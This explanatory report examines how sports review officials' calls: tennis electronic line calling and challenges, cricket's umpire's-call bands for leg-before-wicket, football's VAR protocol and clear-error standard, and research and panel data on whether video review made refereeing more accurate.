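Saving time is a weaker reason for the change. From 2006 to 2008, players made just under four challenges per match, each lasting 20 to 30 seconds, for a total of less than two minutes. Tennis Abstract's *How Much Is a Challenge Worth?* reports that men made nearly nine challenges per match at one Australian Open, but even those would have taken about four minutes at most. Cost could count for or against the change, since a tournament no longer has to pay and house large teams of line judges but needs cameras and operators on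 every court.

Some players also found challenges a distraction. A player who thought a ball was out during a rally had to decide at once whether to stop and challenge, and would lose the point if the challenge failed. Taylor Fritz said at Wimbledon in 2025 that he was glad not to have to think about this. Mirra Andreeva said she found it easier not to pay attention to whether a call was right.

### No appeal against the machine

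By 2026 only one of the four Grand Slams, the sport's biggest tournaments, still had line judges:

| Tournament | Surface | Who calls the lines in 2026 | What a player can do about a line call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Open | Hard court | ELC, on every court since 2021 | No challenge |
| French Open | Clay | Line judges and the chair umpire | Ask the umpire to inspect the mark |
| Wimbledon | Grass | ELC since 2025 | No challenge |
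| US Open | Hard court | ELC, permanent since 2022 | No challenge |

The Australian Open tells spectators that calls are now "immediate and final". Under the challenge system, players could ask Hawk-Eye to review an official's call, but they couldn't appeal against Hawk-Eye's decision. When the machine makes the first call, players can't appeal at all. At Wimbledon they may still ask to see a replay on the screen, but it comes from the system that made the call and can't change it.

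Several players objected when Wimbledon made the switch. In Sky Sports' *Wimbledon*, a report from the 2025 tournament, Emma Raducanu said that a shot by Aryna Sabalenka was "for sure out" and that she didn't trust the system. Jack Draper doubted that it was completely accurate, because the mark it showed for one ball didn't match what the chalk should have shown. Belinda Bencic said most players she talked to shared her distrust, though she said she felt "a little bit stupid" questioning an electronic call. Novak Djokovic thought the technology probably made fewer mistakes than line judges, and Fritz preferred it.

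A player's certainty is weak evidence against the machine. The players Mather studied were less accurate than line judges, and Hawk-Eye's average error is a few millimetres. Sonay Kartal, another British player, said that because of her height she sometimes loses sight of where her shots land at the far baseline. Bencic's point that television viewers can see balls land out isn't conclusive either, because a skidding ball can look out even on a replay. But the complaints are hard to refute, because players have no independent measurement to compare with the tracking.

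Before the tournament, Wimbledon's chief executive, Sally Bolton, called the technology "sufficiently robust". She still expressed "absolute confidence" in it after operators mistakenly switched off part of the system during a match.

Tournament organisers did act on a more practical complaint, made by both Raducanu and Sabalenka, that the recorded calls were sometimes hard to hear over the crowd. The organisers' changes made the calls clearer but no easier to contest. For 2026, Wimbledon added "out" and "fault" signs to its scoreboards, citing feedback on ELC, according to AP's *Wimbledon introduces video review on six courts for this year's tournament* (2026). The US Open put red lights on the net posts of its two main courts, according to Dickson's *US Open's new red-light system enhances service fault and out calls* (2026).

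In 2026 Wimbledon gave players a way to contest other decisions by introducing video review on six courts for the chair umpire's judgement calls, such as whether the ball bounced twice or touched a player. Players can request any number of reviews, so they have more opportunities to question the umpire than they ever had under the line-call challenge system. The reviews don't cover ELC calls, according to Reuters' *Wimbledon to introduce video review technology* (2026).

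Tennis could also have kept player challenges and removed the limit on them. Tennis Canada's *Review Electronic Line Calling Procedures for Players* (2026) allows players at its outdoor junior nationals unlimited reviews. The machine's ruling is final, and if it can't produce one, the original call stands. Players can't run out of challenges under these rules, but a wrong call is still corrected only if a player notices it.

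### Why the French Open is different

At the 2025 French Open, Elena Rybakina was facing a break point against Iga Swiatek when a line judge called Rybakina's second serve out. Swiatek began walking to her chair, but the chair umpire, Kader Nouni, inspected the mark in the clay, found that the ball had clipped the line and gave Rybakina a first serve. Swiatek later agreed that the ball seemed to have touched the line.

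Players have no such easy way to settle a disagreement between the mark and the machine. *Still seeing it, still calling it* (2025), from the WTA, which runs the women's tour, describes two disputes in Madrid that spring. Alexander Zverev thought a ball that ELC had called in was out, so he photographed the mark. In another match, the system made no "out" call on a serve by Zheng Qinwen, but the chair umpire studied the mark and called the serve out, so officials don't seem to have treated the machine as final in every case. Madison Keys said it gets "a little bit tricky" when a player is staring at a mark that looks clearly out and the board shows the ball touching the line.

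The French federation decided in September 2025 to keep line judges for the 2026 Roland Garros. SuperSport's *Roland Garros to keep line judges for 2026 tournament* (2025) reports that the organisers consider the human eye more reliable than electronic systems on clay. National pride was also involved. In a statement quoted by Yardbarker (2025), the federation praised French officiating and noted that 284 of the 404 officials at the 2025 event were French. Its president, Gilles Moretton, said he wanted to keep line judges as long as possible. But in LaPresse's *Tennis Roland Garros line judges to remain in place until 2026* (2025), he acknowledged that the players were "driving the train" and could force a change if they all refused to play without an electronic system.

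A plausible technical reason for caution is that clay changes constantly with the weather, which makes tracking harder (AP, 2026). To work out where a ball landed, Hawk-Eye needs the height of the ground. If a ball comes down at 20 degrees and the surface is 1 mm lower than the height the system uses, the ball will land nearly 3 mm beyond the predicted spot. That could reverse a very close call, but it wouldn't explain a mark several centimetres away.

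The tournament's director, Amélie Mauresmo, defended the policy in 2026 after a disputed call in Casper Ruud's match against João Fonseca. Late in a tie-break, a line judge called Fonseca's shot out, the chair umpire overruled, and the electronic system then showed the ball long. Fonseca won the set and the match. In Tennis Majors' *The machine is not 100% reliable* (2026), Mauresmo said the tournament would keep trusting people because the technology was not completely reliable on clay. She also said she didn't know whether it was less reliable than the human eye. Her argument depends on that comparison, since line judges and umpires aren't completely reliable either. According to AP's *French Open chief Mauresmo backs human judgment after Ruud controversy* (2026), Ruud called the shot "marginal" and Mauresmo left the arrangement for 2027 open.

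Human officiating doesn't guarantee that a player's appeal will be heard, either. In June 2026 Sumit Nagal complained about the umpiring in a clay-court match in Poznan, on the tier below the main tour, where people still called the lines. He said he had raised his hand at once to appeal against a ball he thought was out, but the umpire hadn't seen him and then refused to inspect the mark. Nagal felt he couldn't even defend himself, according to IANS's *Sumit Nagal slams umpiring at ATP Challenger event* (2026).

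Tennis Majors reports that players would prefer the same system at every tournament, with the umpire able to overrule the machine on clay when the mark plainly contradicts it. This would let players appeal again, but clay marks can mislead, so umpires who relied on them for close calls would sometimes overturn correct rulings. The power would be easier to defend if umpires used it only when the mark was centimetres from where the machine placed the ball, because a gap that large suggests that the system has lost track of the ball or that someone is looking at the wrong mark.

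## How wrong must a call be before it is overturned?

A standard of review sets how wrong a first call must appear before a reviewer with better evidence may change it. One example would be a rule that let a clay-court umpire overrule the machine only when the mark was centimetres away. The first call there would be the machine's, but in most sports it is a person's. The term "standard of review" comes from law, where appeal courts decide some questions afresh and defer to the trial judge on others. Oldfather and Fernholz's *Comparative Procedure on a Sunday Afternoon* treats video replay in the National Football League (NFL), the top league in American football, as an appeal of this kind.

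In tennis challenges and baseball's ABS, the tracking result replaces the original call even if the ball was only a millimetre on the other side of the line. In cricket, the umpire's call stands when the tracking result falls inside a marginal band. Football's VAR protocol requires a clear error. In baseball's older replay system, which covers questions such as whether a runner reached a base before the ball, a replay official needs clear and convincing evidence to change the call.

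Since 2026, a major-league umpire's call on a pitch has carried no weight under review, while a call at first base still carries a lot. The difference makes some sense, because a machine measures the pitch against a zone with exact edges, whereas a person has to judge from video when the ball entered the fielder's glove and when the runner's foot touched the base.

### The same ball, out and not out

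The effect of deference is clearest in cricket's leg-before-wicket (LBW) rule. The bowler's delivery usually bounces once before it reaches the batter. If it then hits the batter's body without touching the bat first, the umpire must judge where it bounced, where it struck the batter, and whether it would have hit the wicket. The batter can't be out LBW if the ball bounced outside the wicket on the leg side, which is the side behind the batter's legs.

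The International Cricket Council, the sport's world governing body, sets out exact thresholds in the ICC's playing conditions for the 2026 men's T20 World Cup. The ECB uses the same ones in English domestic cricket. For a batter who made a genuine attempt to play the ball, they are:

| Question | Against the batter | Umpire's call | In the batter's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the ball bounce? | Its centre was in line with the wicket or on the off side | No such band | Its centre was outside the wicket on the leg side |
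| Where did it strike the batter? | Its centre was in line with the wicket | Part of the ball was in line, but not its centre | No part of the ball was in line |
| Would it have hit the wicket? | Yes, with its centre inside the outline of the stumps and bails | Yes, but with its centre outside that outline | No |

A "not out" call changes to "out" only if all three answers go against the batter, while an "out" call is reversed if even one answer is in the batter's favour.

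A cricket ball has a radius of about 3.6 cm. Suppose one bounces in line, strikes the pad in line, and would have passed the wicket with its centre 1 cm outside the edge of the leg stump, so that 2.6 cm of its width would have hit the stump. The umpire's decision stands, whether the batter is challenging an "out" or the fielding captain is challenging a "not out". Whatever the umpire had said, the batter would be out if the ball's centre had been 1 cm inside the edge, and not out if it had been 4 cm outside, because the ball would then have missed the stump.

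The wicket is 22.9 cm wide, so a ball can hit it with its centre anywhere within a span of about 30 cm. Umpire's call covers roughly a quarter of that span.

A team keeps its review if the challenge fails only because of umpire's call. At the T20 World Cup each team could make two unsuccessful reviews per innings, and in most English domestic matches the limit is one.

The obvious reason for a band is that the system's projection of the ball's path can be wrong, but the band lies entirely on the hitting side of the boundary between hitting and missing. To overturn a "not out" decision, the system must show the centre of the ball inside the wicket, so the projection could be 3 cm out and the ball would still have hit. An "out" decision is overturned if the system shows the ball missing by even 1 mm, although no system can reliably tell such a miss from a touch. The rule therefore allows for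 tracking error when the error would hurt the batter, but not when it would hurt the bowler, which fits cricket's tradition of giving the batter the benefit of the doubt.

The rules on distance also favour the batter. If the ball struck the batter 300 cm or more from the stumps, a "not out" decision stands even when the projection shows the ball hitting the middle of the wicket. It also stands between 250 and 300 cm if the ball had travelled less than 40 cm since it bounced, presumably because the cameras recorded too little of its new path. In both cases, a projected miss still reverses an "out" decision.

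Projection also can't explain why there is a band for where the ball struck the batter. The cameras record that point much as they record the bounce, which has no band.

Since a rule change in 2025, the umpire's original decision can count even on a question the umpire may not have considered. Suppose the umpire gives a batter out caught, but replays show that the ball hit the pad and never touched the bat. The third umpire then checks for LBW. Wisden's *ICC playing conditions* reports that the original "out" now still applies to this second check. If the tracking result is marginal, the batter is out, even if the umpire thought the ball would have missed the stumps.

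Virat Kohli, then India's captain, said umpire's call was "creating a lot of confusion" and suggested giving the batter out if any part of the ball would have hit the stumps. The ICC kept the rule, according to *Umpire's call upheld as ICC makes DRS tweaks*. Officials choose the margin, as they do the top of baseball's strike zone, and the ICC has moved it several times. *'Umpire's Call' overhaul for DRS* describes an early version in which more than half the ball had to hit a zone that reached only to the middle of the outer stumps. The ICC widened that zone, later raised it to the top of the bails, and since June 2025 has used the actual outline of the stumps and bails. Each change let the machine overrule "not out" on balls that had previously been the umpire's call.

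For evidence other than tracking, such as a replay of a low catch, cricket sets the standard in words rather than centimetres. The third umpire needs "a high degree of confidence" that the decision should change, and otherwise reports that the replays are inconclusive. The playing conditions forbid the third umpire to answer in probabilities, so an on-field umpire who formally makes the final decision will never hear that a catch was probably good.

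### A penalty appeal under the VAR protocol

Football cannot define a "clear and obvious error" in centimetres when judging whether a tackle was a foul, so it relies on a procedure.

If an attacker goes down in the penalty area after a tackle and the referee waves play on, that counts as a decision. IFAB does not allow referees to give no decision and leave the matter to the VAR, because it expects this would lead to weak officiating, too many reviews and serious problems if the technology failed. Officials may delay a whistle or flag only when an attacker is about to score or has a clear run towards the penalty area.

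The VAR checks the footage while the match continues. The VAR can hear everything the officials say to one another but has to press a button to speak to the referee. If the footage doesn't suggest a clear error, the VAR usually says nothing, which the protocol calls a "silent check".

If the VAR recommends a review and the referee agrees, the referee waits until neither team is attacking, stops play and draws the outline of a screen in the air. The referee should judge how hard a tackle was by watching it at normal speed on the pitchside monitor, and may ask for other angles. Slow motion is meant for facts, such as where the players made contact. The referee alone makes the final decision. The review has no time limit, but once play has stopped and restarted, the referee can go back only for mistaken identity or for a few sending-off offences such as violent conduct.

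The clear-error test formally applies to every reviewable decision, including offside. But competitions that measure offside to the millimetre correct the assistant's flag whenever the measurement contradicts it, so the first call has almost no effect on the final decision. The test mainly protects referees' judgement calls from being overturned.

IFAB's *Law changes 2026/27* (2026) extended the list of reviewable decisions, which now has five categories:

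| Decision | What the VAR may check | Change for 2026/27 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Whether the ball crossed the line or had gone out earlier; attackers' fouls, handballs and offsides in the build-up | None |
| Penalty | Whether there was an offence and where; attackers' offences beforehand; offences when the kick is taken | None |
| Red card | Straight red cards and clearly incorrect second yellows | Second yellows added |
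| Mistaken identity | Which player committed the offence | Now includes a player from the other team |
| Corner kick | A clearly incorrect award, if the referee can correct it at once | New, and optional for each competition |

The change on second yellows followed a case in Italy in February 2026, when the referee sent off Juventus defender Pierre Kalulu for a second booking after Inter Milan's Alessandro Bastoni fell under minimal contact. Adomonline's *Wider VAR scope and more countdowns for World Cup* reports that the head of Italian refereeing appointments called the decision "clearly wrong" and said the VAR had no power to correct it. A Premier League panel had found 17 wrongful dismissals for two yellows over the previous two seasons.

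The VAR still can't recommend a second yellow that the referee failed to give, as Sky Sports notes. The same Premier League panel counted seven such errors in 2025–26 and no wrongful dismissals for two yellows, so the new power would not have corrected any second-yellow errors that season. Lawmakers feared that checking for missing cards would mean examining every challenge by a player already booked. To limit delays at corners, they allow a correction only if the referee can make it immediately. If the team takes the kick quickly, the decision stands however wrong it was.

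The list may grow again. At the 2026 World Cup, the VAR could also recommend a review if an attacker committed a clear offence before a corner or free kick was taken and it led directly to a goal or penalty. IFAB's *Circular no. 34* (2026) lets other competitions trial that power. Officials at the tournament also used the mistaken-identity rule against diving. IFAB says this was well received, but it won't allow it elsewhere until it has finished a wider review of the protocol.

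### Who may ask for a review

IFAB refuses review requests from players and coaches because, it says, the VAR already checks every relevant incident, so "there is no need". This is a good argument as far as accuracy goes, because an automatic check, unlike a tennis challenge, doesn't depend on the wronged side noticing the mistake.

But a team that believes it was wrongly denied a penalty can't make the referee look again, and after a silent check it won't learn what the VAR thought of the incident.

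Football also has a cheaper system, Football Video Support, in which teams can request reviews. FIFA's *What is Football Video Support?* (2024) describes it as a response to national associations that couldn't afford VARs. No video official watches the match. A head coach requests a review by twirling a finger in the air and handing a card to the fourth official. The referee then goes to the monitor, where an operator plays the footage. Players can ask their coach to make a request. In the trials, each team was expected to have two requests per match and to keep any that succeeded. The fourth official checks goals without needing a request.

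FIFA first tried the system at a youth tournament in Zurich in May 2024. By January 2026, according to IFAB, FIFA tournaments and some domestic competitions were using it, still as a trial. STV reports that Mark Bullingham, chief executive of the English FA, has hinted that the wider game could move towards challenges.

Football Video Support lets coaches request reviews but keeps the clear-error test. It is designed for matches with one to four cameras, and FIFA warns that the footage "will often be inconclusive", in which case the original decision stands. Under the same test, a call is therefore harder to overturn in a small league than in the Premier League, because a coach with three camera angles is less likely to prove a clear error.

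### The case against deference

In 1999 the NFL introduced an even stricter replay rule, which let the referee reverse a call only on "indisputable visual evidence". The law professor Mitchell Berman criticised this standard in his article "Replay" and, more briefly, in Slate.

Berman's main argument is that reversing every call that is more likely wrong than right would leave the fewest errors. Suppose officials review 100 calls and correctly believe that each is 70% likely to be wrong. Reversing them all would leave about 30 wrong rulings, while letting them all stand because none is indisputably wrong would leave about 70. Criminal courts knowingly accept more errors than this standard would produce, because they consider it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. Berman finds no comparable reason to think a wrong reversal in sport is much worse than a wrong first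 call. *The Evidentiary Threshold for Instant Replay Reversal is Too High* (2015) makes a similar complaint, noting that the NFL's wording appears to demand more than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

NFL coaches still won 40% to 50% of their challenges. Berman suspects that referees sometimes ignored the standard, but points out that American prosecutors win about 90% of their cases under a demanding standard because they mostly bring strong ones. Coaches also had reason to be selective, since a failed challenge lost them a timeout, and their success rate had risen from 29% in 1999. In systems that gave no deference to the official's call, baseball players won 54% of their ABS challenges in 2026 (Blum, 2026, *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*), and tennis players won about 38% in the challenge system's early years. An overturn rate is therefore very weak evidence of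 the standard being applied. Guggenheim, in an essay on the 1999 rule, was more certain than Berman that NFL referees were departing from their standard, and thought they had reversed far more calls than it allowed.

The best reply to Berman concerns the cost of stopping play. Mungan (2025), in *Optimal Real-Time Review Standards*, builds a model of when a VAR should alert the referee. Let *w* be the probability that the referee's call is wrong, *s* the chance that the referee will change it after a review, *C* the cost of a wrong decision and *K* the cost of the interruption. A change corrects an error with probability *w* and creates one with probability 1 − *w*, so the net gain in accuracy is 2*w* − 1. The VAR should intervene if

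*s* × (2*w* − 1) × *C* ≥ *K*, which is the same as *w* ≥ ½ + *K* ÷ (2*sC*).

If interruptions did no harm, the threshold would be 50%, as Berman says. If the referee changes nine calls in ten after a review and a wrong decision is twice as harmful as a stoppage, the threshold is 78%. If a wrong decision is ten times as harmful, it falls to 56%. Mungan also shows that the VAR should intervene more readily when something important has happened since the incident. If the defending team in the example above had then scored at the other end, a wrong decision would deny the attackers a penalty and let the goal against them stand. If that doubled *C*, the harm of a wrong decision, from twice to four times that of a stoppage, the threshold would fall from 78% to 64%.

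This supports a high bar for interrupting the match, but not for the decision that follows. Once the referee is at the monitor, most of the delay has already happened, so it is no longer a reason to keep a call that looks 70% likely to be wrong. IFAB applies the clear-error test at that stage too, though it also insists that accuracy is "more important than speed". A strict test may even lengthen a review if officials keep searching for an angle that settles the matter.

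The blog post *sports rules for reviewing audio-visual evidence* defends strict standards on different grounds. It argues that professional sport is mainly entertainment and watching officials deliberate isn't exciting, so replay should correct only blunders that most fans would recognise as they happened. This standard would rule out most offside reviews. It would also leave uncorrected the errors that people can see only on replay, which are the ones that made leagues want video.

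### What the first call is worth

Measurement error doesn't justify deferring to the official on a very close line call in tennis, because the official's call is even weaker evidence than the tracking system's. If a line judge's errors have a standard deviation of 40 mm, the judge will be right about a ball 1 mm from the edge 51% of the time. A ball that the tracking system measures as 1 mm in has a 59% chance of being in, which isn't much better, but adding the judge's opinion would hardly change that probability.

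Berman's argument doesn't carry over easily to tackles in football. It relied on the NFL not letting referees review judgement calls such as holding. The calls they could review had a right answer, and video usually showed it. VARs review penalties and red cards, which may have no right answer. If 60 of 100 experienced referees would give a penalty for a tackle and 40 would not, a VAR from the majority who overrules a referee from the minority has only replaced one reasonable opinion with another. A high bar limits reversals to decisions that hardly any competent referee would defend, though officials can still disagree about whether an error is clear.

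Deferring to the original call means that identical incidents can end differently. One referee gives a penalty and another doesn't, and both decisions stand because neither is clearly wrong. Kohli made this kind of objection to umpire's call. Removing deference wouldn't fully solve the problem, because under a challenge system two identical pitches can still get different rulings if a player challenges only one of them. Treating all pitches alike requires a system that calls every one.

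Sports bodies also defend deference as a way to protect officials' authority. Berman doubts that it does, since television viewers see the mistake whether or not anyone corrects it, and may respect officials less for leaving it in place. How much players and fans will forgive probably depends on whether they know why a call survived. The NFL's referees' manual made a useful distinction by telling officials to announce that a call "stands" only if there wasn't enough evidence to decide, and that it was "confirmed" if the video showed it was right. In cricket, the words "umpire's call" on the ground's big screen give much the same information. After a silent check in football, a team can't tell whether the VAR agreed with the referee or thought the referee was probably wrong, but not clearly enough to intervene.

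## Did video review make football refereeing more accurate, and why is it still disputed?

Video review almost certainly made football's most important decisions more accurate. The size of the improvement is harder to measure, because most of these decisions can only be checked against the opinions of other people who have watched the same footage.

### The early trials

The most widely quoted figures come from *Video assistant referees (VAR)* (Spitz, Wagemans and colleagues, 2021), which studied 2,195 competitive matches in 13 countries. *Psychology at the screen* (Walker, Staniforth and colleagues, 2026) reports that the matches took place in the 2016/17 and 2017/18 seasons. VARs made 9,732 checks, four to five per match, which led to 795 reviews. Referees' first decisions were correct 92.1% of the time, compared with 98.3% for decisions after VAR intervention.

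The share of wrong decisions therefore fell from 7.9% to 1.7%, so review removed nearly four errors in five. If those percentages applied to every check, VARs corrected about 600 decisions, or one every three or four matches. Other early estimates were similar. The Economist's *VAR increases refereeing accuracy, but not the total penalty count*, written during the 2018 World Cup, reported that officials in Germany and Italy claimed VAR had cut errors by 80%, and that IFAB put the error rate at 1.1% with VAR and 7% without.

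In the study by Spitz and colleagues, other referees determined the correct decision. According to Walker and colleagues, between five and ten referees judged the incidents, and the researchers excluded "grey zone" decisions on which the referees did not all agree. This was sensible, because a decision can't be marked right or wrong without an agreed correct answer. But it means that the 98.3% figure applies only to incidents that referees agree about, and the fiercest arguments are usually about the others.

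The study also compared each referee's first decision with the final one in the same match, rather than comparing matches with and without VAR. Referees who know a colleague is checking may make their first calls more or less carefully, and this design can't detect either change. The University of Agder's *VAR has made referees much more accurate* presents the two percentages as the effect of introducing VAR, but the comparison doesn't establish that.

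Accuracy percentages also depend on how many easy decisions they include. VARs check every goal, and most goals are clearly valid. Suppose referees get 80 of 100 difficult decisions right. If researchers add 100 obvious goals to the sample, accuracy rises to 90% even though the refereeing is no better. This may partly explain why referees' accuracy ranges from 50% to 93.1% in the earlier studies that Walker and colleagues cite.

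### The Premier League's panel

The Premier League has a longer and more recent record. In 2022 its clubs created the Key Match Incidents (KMI) panel so that the refereeing body, now called Pro Ref, would no longer assess its own work. According to the league, the panel has three former players or coaches and one representative each from the league and Pro Ref. They watch clips of each incident, discuss it and vote on whether the referee was right. If they decide the referee was wrong, they vote on whether the mistake was clear and obvious enough that the VAR should have intervened.

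Many of the votes are easy. In August 2026 Manchester City appealed for a penalty because the ball had touched a Crystal Palace player's arm. The Premier League's *2026 27 KMI Match Round 2 decisions* (2026) records a 5–0 vote that the referee was right to refuse the penalty, because the ball had hit the player's thigh first.

A BBC report republished by Adomonline gives the panel's totals for four full seasons, and *Pro Ref admits VAR error over Gyokeres handball* (2026) gives the current one:

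| Season | VAR failed to intervene | VAR intervention wrongly changed a decision | Referee wrongly rejected the VAR's advice | Total VAR errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022/23 | 27 | 11 | 0 | 38 |
| 2023/24 | 25 | 5 | 1 | 31 |
| 2024/25 | 13 | 5 | 0 | 18 |
| 2025/26 | 20 | 3 | 2 | 25 |
| 2026/27, first 11 rounds | not given | not given | not given | 6 |

A season has 380 matches, so VAR errors fell from one every 10 matches in 2022/23 to one every 15 in 2025/26. The panel had counted seven errors at the same stage of 2025/26, so the current season looks much like the last.

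The drop from 38 errors to 18 is too large to put down to luck. If errors happened at random and at a steady rate, two seasons would differ by that much only about once in a hundred times. The later rise from 18 to 25 could easily be luck, since a gap of seven or more would occur about a third of the time.

These totals leave out many wrong decisions. In 2025/26 the panel found another 29 that were wrong, but not clearly enough for the VAR to act. It also found that referees had missed nine second yellow cards and wrongly shown three, compared with seven and eight the season before. Altogether, 66 decisions the panel considered wrong stood in 2025/26, or about one every six matches.

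VARs overturned 105 decisions that season, and the panel disagreed with three of those changes. By the panel's judgment, then, referees made about 165 errors and video review corrected 102 of them, just over 60%. That is lower than the nearly 80% in the early trials, partly because the panel counts disputed incidents and second yellow cards, which VARs couldn't yet review.

### Why a vote is a weak benchmark

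Engineers can use a high-speed camera to check whether a ball-tracking system correctly recorded where the ball landed, but they have no similar test for whether a shove in the penalty area was a foul, because that depends partly on judgment.

The panel was unanimous about only five of the 20 missed interventions in 2025/26, and it split 3–2 on eight. If one member of the majority had voted the other way on each of those eight, the season's total would have been 17 instead of 25, and the league could have reported an improvement on the year before. Different results in other close votes could just as easily have raised the total. It is also odd to call a mistake "clear and obvious" when two of the five trained people who studied it disagree.

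Suppose 60% of all qualified panellists would call a certain incident a clear error. A random panel of five would still vote the other way about 32% of the time. A bigger panel's verdict would be more predictable, but only as a measure of majority opinion.

Official bodies can also disagree. In December 2026 the KMI panel ruled that a referee had been right to send off Manchester United's Leny Yoro at Liverpool, even though a Football Association commission had overturned Yoro's suspension.

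The panel's standard also depends partly on league policy, because the panel judges VARs by the Premier League's high threshold for intervention. If the league raised the threshold, some VAR errors would become correct decisions not to intervene, and the total would fall without any change on the pitch. If there were no threshold, the 29 lesser mistakes of 2025/26 would also count, bringing the total to 54. The figures are therefore better evidence of how well VARs follow the league's instructions than of how often teams get the right decision.

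### Penalties, home advantage and added time

Researchers can do without a panel by looking at results, such as how many penalties referees give or how often home teams win, but nobody knows what the right numbers would be.

Halfway through the 2018 World Cup, referees had given 16 penalties in 32 matches, twice the tournament's usual rate, and six of them followed a VAR intervention. Without those six, the total would have been close to normal. The Economist nevertheless concluded that VAR did not increase the number of penalties overall. The effect probably depends on how readily VARs intervene. English VARs missed 20 interventions in 2025/26, including 14 for penalties that the panel thought the referee should have given.

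VAR's effect on goals also seems to vary between leagues. Rogerson and colleagues' *Meta-analysis of the effects of VAR on goals scored* (2024) cites research in which goals fell in Italy's top league after VAR arrived but did not change significantly in Germany's.

VAR can only partly correct any bias towards home teams, because it doesn't cover many of a referee's decisions, including how much time to add at the end of a match. Walker and colleagues describe a study by Kocsoy of 9,018 matches in six European leagues between 2018 and 2023, of which 3,550 went into added time with one goal between the teams. Referees allowed 44 seconds less added time when the home team was ahead than when the visitors were, and the difference grew to 50 seconds when there was a crowd. Crowds may influence referees, but visiting teams may also waste more time when they are protecting a lead, which could account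 for some of the difference.

### A correct check and a wrong result

The best-known VAR error in England came from miscommunication rather than from judgement or measurement. On September 30, 2023, with the score at 0–0, Luis Díaz put the ball in the net for Liverpool at Tottenham, and the assistant referee flagged for offside. The VAR correctly saw from the footage that Díaz was onside, but mistakenly thought the referee had given a goal. He told the referee "check complete", meaning that the goal stood. The referee took this to mean that the offside decision stood, and Tottenham restarted play with a free kick.

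The replay operator noticed the mistake within seconds, and another official in the video room suggested stopping the match. The VAR said he couldn't do anything, because the protocol doesn't let a referee go back to such a decision once play has restarted. Liverpool lost 2–1 to an own goal in added time. The refereeing body admitted "significant human error" that evening and published the audio a few days later.

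"Check complete" tells the referee only that the VAR agrees with the decision on the field, so it is dangerous when the two have different decisions in mind. If the VAR had said "onside, award the goal", the referee would have known at once that something was wrong. The time limit on corrections protected only a few seconds of play here, though a limit is reasonable because it stops officials from cancelling ten minutes of play. Liverpool also couldn't contest the decision in time, because their players couldn't hear the conversation and didn't know that the VAR thought the goal was good. Korean baseball had the same kind of mismatch between a ruling and its announcement, and responded by letting the teams listen.

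### Offside by a shoulder

On the opening weekend of VAR in the Premier League, in August 2019, Gabriel Jesus scored for Manchester City at West Ham. The VAR disallowed the goal because Raheem Sterling's shoulder had been fractionally offside in the build-up. City won 5–0, so the decision didn't affect the result, but similar rulings followed all season and became one of the main complaints about VAR.

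One of critics' two objections was that the cameras of the time could not measure offside so finely, since an attacker can move several centimetres between frames. The league largely answered this in 2021 by drawing thicker lines, which added a tolerance. Mike Riley, then the head of English refereeing, said the change would have restored 20 goals that VARs had disallowed the season before. Those 20 rulings were correct under the rules at the time but would have been errors a season later, which is another reason to be careful with accuracy figures.

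The other objection was that an attacker whose shoulder is a centimetre ahead gains no real advantage, so disallowing the goal doesn't serve the purpose of the offside law. Only a change in the law could address this objection, not better measurement.

### Breel Embolo's second yellow card

When Switzerland played Argentina at the 2026 World Cup, the referee showed a yellow card to Argentina's Leandro Paredes for a challenge on Breel Embolo. The VAR intervened under a new mistaken-identity rule, which lets officials move a card to a player on the other team. The referee then booked Embolo for simulation (pretending to have been fouled). It was his second yellow card, so he was sent off. According to Hiru News, he was the first player sent off as a result of the rule.

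IFAB later explained that a VAR may review a yellow card only to identify who committed the offence the referee had penalised, "not to review or alter the offence". In this match, the referee had penalised a foul and then changed the decision to a dive, which is a different offence. UEFA, European football's governing body, also tells its referees not to use the rule to reconsider the offence itself.

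The final decision may still have been fairer than the original. If Embolo dived, he deserved a card and Paredes did not. People who care only about accuracy might approve of the review, even if others object that it went beyond the limits of the VAR's power. Most people would take the rule to be about booking the wrong player, but within one tournament it had become a way to reconsider whether there had been a foul at all.

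Video can't determine how far back a referee should look for an earlier offence, a question raised by two contested World Cup reviews (Western University, 2026). The footage shows what happened before a goal, but someone still has to decide which part of it counts as the same passage of play.

### Too much review or too little?

UEFA thinks VAR has drifted from its original purpose. In July 2026 the refereeing heads of all 55 European associations met UEFA's refereeing officers and agreed that VARs should intervene only when a decision is "blatantly incorrect" or the referee has missed a clear incident. UEFA's *European football aligns on refereeing matters ahead of 2026/27 season* states that "VAR is not meant to re-referee the game" and that referees must stay at the centre of decision-making. It also says long, detailed reviews are often a sign that the original decision was not clearly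 wrong. theScore's *UEFA referees' chief urges end to 'microscopic VAR intervention'* reports that UEFA's refereeing director, Roberto Rosetti, had already complained that "we forgot the reason why VAR was introduced".

If a VAR needs several minutes and six camera angles to decide whether a tackle or handball was an obvious foul, it probably wasn't. The length of a review is a less useful test for questions of fact, because a long search for the right angle may show beyond doubt that the ball went out of play. Rosetti makes a similar distinction in UEFA's *Roberto Rosetti outlines key refereeing priorities ahead of knockout phase* (2026), calling the technology "excellent" for objective decisions such as offside and urging caution with subjective ones. UEFA's campaign therefore does little for people who object to players being ruled offside by a shoulder.

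UEFA has also accepted every addition to what a VAR may review in 2026/27. It wants VARs to intervene only for worse mistakes, but in more kinds of decision, so the total number of interventions could rise or fall. To make the threshold more consistent, it has published *Clear Line*, a library of more than 100 videos showing when a VAR should and shouldn't intervene. This may help, but errors that officials need the videos to recognise aren't obvious in the everyday sense.

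Overturned decisions in England's top league fell every season, from 116 in 2022/23 to 105 in 2025/26, when VARs intervened less than in any of the league's seven seasons with the system. England also had the lowest rate of reviews among Europe's top leagues. The 105 overturned decisions amount to one every 3.6 matches, about the same correction rate as the early trials suggest.

Delays have also become shorter, averaging 47 seconds per match in 2025/26, down from 64 two seasons earlier. In the early trials, the median check took 22 seconds and the median review at the monitor took 62. The 47-second average includes both matches with no noticeable delay and matches in which everyone waits several minutes to find out whether a goal counts.

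Recent complaints in England have often been that the VAR did too little. On November 29, 2026, Arsenal and Manchester City were drawing 2–2 in the sixth minute of added time when Arsenal's Viktor Gyokeres blocked a header with his arm. The referee hadn't seen it clearly and told the VAR there might have been a handball. The VAR decided not to send him to the monitor. According to Sports Mole's *VAR is not the problem, English officials are* (2026), the VAR describes Gyokeres's left hand as "tucked in" in the published audio, although the ball had struck his right arm. Pro Ref later wrote to City that the decision was subjective but the VAR should have recommended a review.

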